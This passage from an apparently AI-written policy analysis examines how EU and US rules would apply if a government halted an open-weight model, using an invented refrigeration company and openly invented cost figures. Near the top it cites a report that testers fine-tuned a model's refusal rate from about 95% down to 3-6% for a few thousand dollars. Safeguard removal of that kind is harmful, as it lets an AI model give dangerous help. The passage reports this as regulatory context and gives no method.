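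Brackenfield looks safe on these numbers, but several points remain unsettled.

The threshold is only an indicator, and the European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines do not bind the courts. A little computation can make a large difference to risk. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the House committees, testers cut the refusal rate of Z.AI's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. That is a significant change in systemic risk on any ordinary reading, and the Commission could argue that whoever distributed the modified model had become its provider. Brackenfield should therefore check that training on refrigerator manuals has not made its own version refuse less often than the original.

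The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not say whether several small modifications count together toward the threshold. It also finds no clear rule on who is responsible for a model modified below the threshold. The implied answer is the original provider, which would make OpenAI, for example, responsible for a refrigerator model it did not know existed. Orrick sees a possible exception when the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name.

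That exception could matter for the laptops. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, by another law firm, concludes that a company selling a lightly fine-tuned chatbot under its own brand is the provider of the AI system but not of the model. Customers of Brackenfield's online service fit this description. The laptops, however, contain the weights themselves under Brackenfield's brand, so a regulator could argue that Brackenfield has supplied a model as well as a product.

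If Brackenfield did become a provider, its duties would cover only the modification. It is unclear how it could recall the modification on its own, because fine-tuning merges it with the original in a single set of weights. Since the original poses systemic risk, the law would presume that the modified version does too. Brackenfield would then have to notify the Commission and meet the testing and security duties of Article 55, a heavy burden for a company of its size.

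If OpenAI responded by excluding Europe from its next open-weight release, Brackenfield could become responsible for the whole model by using it as a replacement. Under the guidelines, if a developer first releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use there, anyone who builds it into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. The rule would probably not apply to gpt-oss-120b, which Europeans could already download.

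### Complaining to the Commission

Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider under Article 89(2), but not anonymously. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out the procedure. The company sends a signed form, in any official EU language, explaining why it counts as a downstream provider and giving reasons for the complaint and, where possible, evidence.

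The complaint must allege that the provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. Brackenfield could not use it to contest the Commission's own request or to claim money, but might get useful information that way. Once the Commission designates gpt-oss-120b, the open-source exemption ends and OpenAI must give documentation to companies that build on the model. Brackenfield could complain if OpenAI provided none.

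The company would need that documentation to judge whether its own version is dangerous. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that downstream developers may be unable to identify risks because they know too little about the underlying model. A refrigeration company also has no staff who can test whether the model would help someone work with pathogens.

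### What national authorities could do to the product

The AI Act treats Brackenfield's assistant as an AI system, separate from the model inside it. Under amendments that the Council of the European Union (2026) published in July, the AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also made the model. Brackenfield's product contains another company's model, so national authorities would normally supervise the product. If Brackenfield became a provider of its fine-tuned model, the AI Office might supervise the product instead. The Office can order corrective measures and impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income for each day of delay. At Brackenfield's revenue of $12 million a year, the maximum would be about $1,600 a day.

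Article 79 gives national authorities their main power to remove a product. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can impose a provisional ban in its own country. Other countries' authorities must do the same unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months.

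This power probably wouldn't cover a refrigerator assistant. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) limits the procedure to systems that are high-risk, prohibited or in breach of the transparency rules. The main duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Once those duties apply, a national authority could more easily act against, for example, a product that ranks emergency patients.

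The gap exists because the rules for systems concern a product's intended purpose. Brackenfield does not sell its assistant as a guide to making pathogens, so the assistant may comply fully even though it contains a model that the Commission has found dangerous.

### What American law would require

No American statute on catastrophic risk lets an official order Brackenfield to stop using gpt-oss-120b, and the model falls below the threshold in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. The hubs and hosting providers in this example voluntarily stop offering the model, but Brackenfield has no legal duty to stop using it.

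The export-control exclusion for published technology protects gpt-oss-120b, but Brackenfield never published its fine-tuned refrigerator model. The Commerce Department could try to require a licence for moving that model from Ohio to Dublin, using the kind of letter it sent to Anthropic. If it succeeded, it would control the fine-tuned model more strictly than the original, which anyone with a copy can still pass on.

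Brackenfield would have less protection if it had built on a Chinese model, because the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules can extend to the use of a model. Existing measures are much narrower. The Department of War put Alibaba, an investor in Moonshot, on its list of Chinese military companies on June 8, 2026. The next month, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) acknowledged in a letter to DoorDash that the listing does not prohibit private companies from using Moonshot's models. The committees nevertheless asked DoorDash for its risk assessments and any plan for replacing the models, so a company may have to justify using a model even when its use is not prohibited.

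Private lawsuits are a more immediate danger. If Brackenfield kept shipping laptops after the finding and someone misused the weights on one of them, the victims' lawyers would cite the finding as proof that the company knew about the risk.

### The first month and the bill

Brackenfield still has its manuals and service records, so it can fine-tune a new model on the same material. The replacement has to fit on the laptops, which rules out the largest models, and it cannot be derived from gpt-oss-120b.

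Training the new model directly on the manuals would be slower but safer than training it on the old model's answers. Those answers already have the right style and detail, but an order written like the July FRONTIER text would also cover a model trained on them, so the finished replacement could be banned too.

No published account of such a migration seems to give its cost, so all of the figures here are invented. The table assumes that Brackenfield's 200 customers each pay $60,000 a year, for total revenue of $12 million, and that the company switches the assistant off for 90 days while it prepares a replacement.

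| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Three engineers for a month, at $15,000 each | $45,000 |
| Retraining | Four engineers for two months, plus ten week-long training runs at $3 per chip-hour | $160,000 |
| Retesting | Specialists check 5,000 answers for 15 minutes each, at $80 an hour | $100,000 |
| Updating laptops | 60 of the 300 need a visit, at $500 each | $30,000 |
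| Downtime | No revenue for 90 days | $2,960,000 |
| Contract penalties | 20 customers each claim 10% of their annual fee | $120,000 |
| **Total** | | **$3,415,000** |

The total is 28% of a year's revenue, and downtime accounts for almost 90% of it. The new model's weights are free, and renting chips to retrain it costs only about $40,000. If the work took six months, DoorDash's upper estimate, the total would rise to about $6.5 million. If Brackenfield could keep the old model running until the new one was ready, it would pay for only the first four items, or $335,000. The right to keep using its copy for three months is therefore worth about $3.1 million to the company.

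### Hosted access compared with self-hosting

Frostwise, another invented company, has the same revenue and sells a similar assistant, but it sends every request to a hosting provider that runs the original gpt-oss-120b. It loses its whole service on the first day, although no law forbids it from using the model.

Frostwise has less work to do afterwards, because it has no weights to secure or laptops to find, and its provider probably offers other models through the same connection. If two engineers adapt the product in a month for $30,000, and the company spends the same $100,000 as Brackenfield on retesting, the total is $1.12 million, including about $986,000 in revenue lost over 30 days.

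Self-hosting therefore makes the technical work more expensive, at $335,000 against $130,000, but it lets Brackenfield avoid the downtime that makes up most of Frostwise's bill. A company that fine-tunes a model on a provider's servers could have to rebuild a custom model with no copy to use in the meantime. It should check that it can download its fine-tuned weights, and download them before any order arrives.

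The regulator, however, can confirm a halt more easily at Frostwise than at Brackenfield. Frostwise's use of the model certainly ends when the provider stops offering it. Brackenfield can promise to delete its copies, but an inspector who finds none on its servers cannot rule out a backup stored elsewhere.

### The first year

If Brackenfield lawfully kept the old model, it would probably lose outside support before it lost the ability to run the model. Model weights seldom get security fixes, but the software that runs them does. If that software's developers dropped support for gpt-oss-120b, Brackenfield would have to maintain its own version of the software or stay on an old one with known flaws.

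Commercial pressure could make Brackenfield stop using the model sooner. No insurer is known to have set terms for a halted model, but one could refuse to cover harm from it when Brackenfield renewed its policy. Hospitals and supermarkets could make removal a condition of their next contracts, much as the House chairs want the federal government to do with Chinese models. Even if Brackenfield's product stayed legal, it could have few buyers, which would help the regulator without any further order.

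None of this pressure affects criminals, who have no insurer or purchasing department to satisfy. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that someone used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. As with Tornado Cash, a drop in users would mostly mean that lawful users had left.

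Companies that stopped using the model would need a replacement. According to Bot Mutiny, the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. A company that dropped gpt-oss-120b might therefore switch to a Chinese model, which is the opposite of what American officials want. Reuters, in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam as American alternatives. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress has also considered a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

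Other companies would choose a closed model, which spares them the work of running it but means they could suddenly lose access. If most of the affected companies picked the same replacement, open or closed, an order against that model would disrupt them all again.

### Reducing the cost to lawful users

A grace period would help companies like Brackenfield most. The government could stop downloads immediately but let existing business users run their copies for 90 days. This would add little danger from a closed product that only refrigerator technicians use, because someone who wants a pathogen can run a private copy anyway. Letting a catastrophic danger continue for three months would be much harder to justify for a public chatbot that answers anyone, or if the danger is that the model will act on its own during ordinary work. The length of the grace period should therefore depend on the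 danger and on who can send the model requests. The United States spared existing users when it restricted foreign-made drones in December 2025. It targeted new models and components, after the Chinese company DJI's drones had become common in American industry.

Some services may need longer. The House chairs would allow narrow waivers from their proposed ban on Chinese models in federal systems, and a halt order could similarly exempt hospitals or power companies. But hackers often target these organisations, so an exemption could expose dangerous weights to theft. Businesses would also stretch the definition of "essential". Brackenfield might claim that it protects vaccines, though a technician can still repair a refrigerator with a printed manual. Applicants should have to show that no substitute exists, and the exemption should expire once one does.

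Congress set a precedent for compensation when it funded a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" Huawei and ZTE equipment, bought mainly by small and rural carriers because it was cheap and worked. Compensating ten thousand companies with Brackenfield's $335,000 migration bill would take $3.35 billion. Their claims would be harder to verify than claims for physical equipment, because a company that downloaded a free file may have no receipt and could exaggerate what it had built. Compensation would also reward businesses that ignored early warnings. Paying a fixed share of documented engineering costs, and nothing for lost revenue, would limit both problems, but a company that had to stop at once would still bear most of its losses.

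An inventory of models would make any of these measures easier to carry out, because companies cannot replace a model they don't know they have. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and their origins. In their letter to DoorDash, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked for each model's developer, version, modifications, source, location and first date of use, with a hash to identify the file where one existed. Small companies would find this burdensome and would have to rely on their suppliers' honesty. A customer of Cursor, for example, could not have listed Moonshot's model before an outsider identified it. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for downstream developers, and binding duties only for those who can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. An inventory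 limited to the main model in each product would be a modest start.

Brackenfield could also keep a tested fallback. If it spent $305,000 in advance on choosing, retraining and retesting a second model, spread over three years, and $100,000 a year on keeping it current, the fallback would cost about $202,000 a year. If an order required an immediate stop, the company would be offline for three days instead of 90 and would save about $3.3 million. The expected savings exceed the cost if the chance of such an order is above roughly 6% a year. Most companies would probably put the chance lower, since no government is known to have issued such an order, and would reasonably decline to pay. A requirement to keep a fallback is therefore easier to justify for hospitals and power companies, where an outage also harms people who have no contract with the supplier. The fallback should come from an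 unrelated model family, because another derivative of gpt-oss-120b could fall under the same order.
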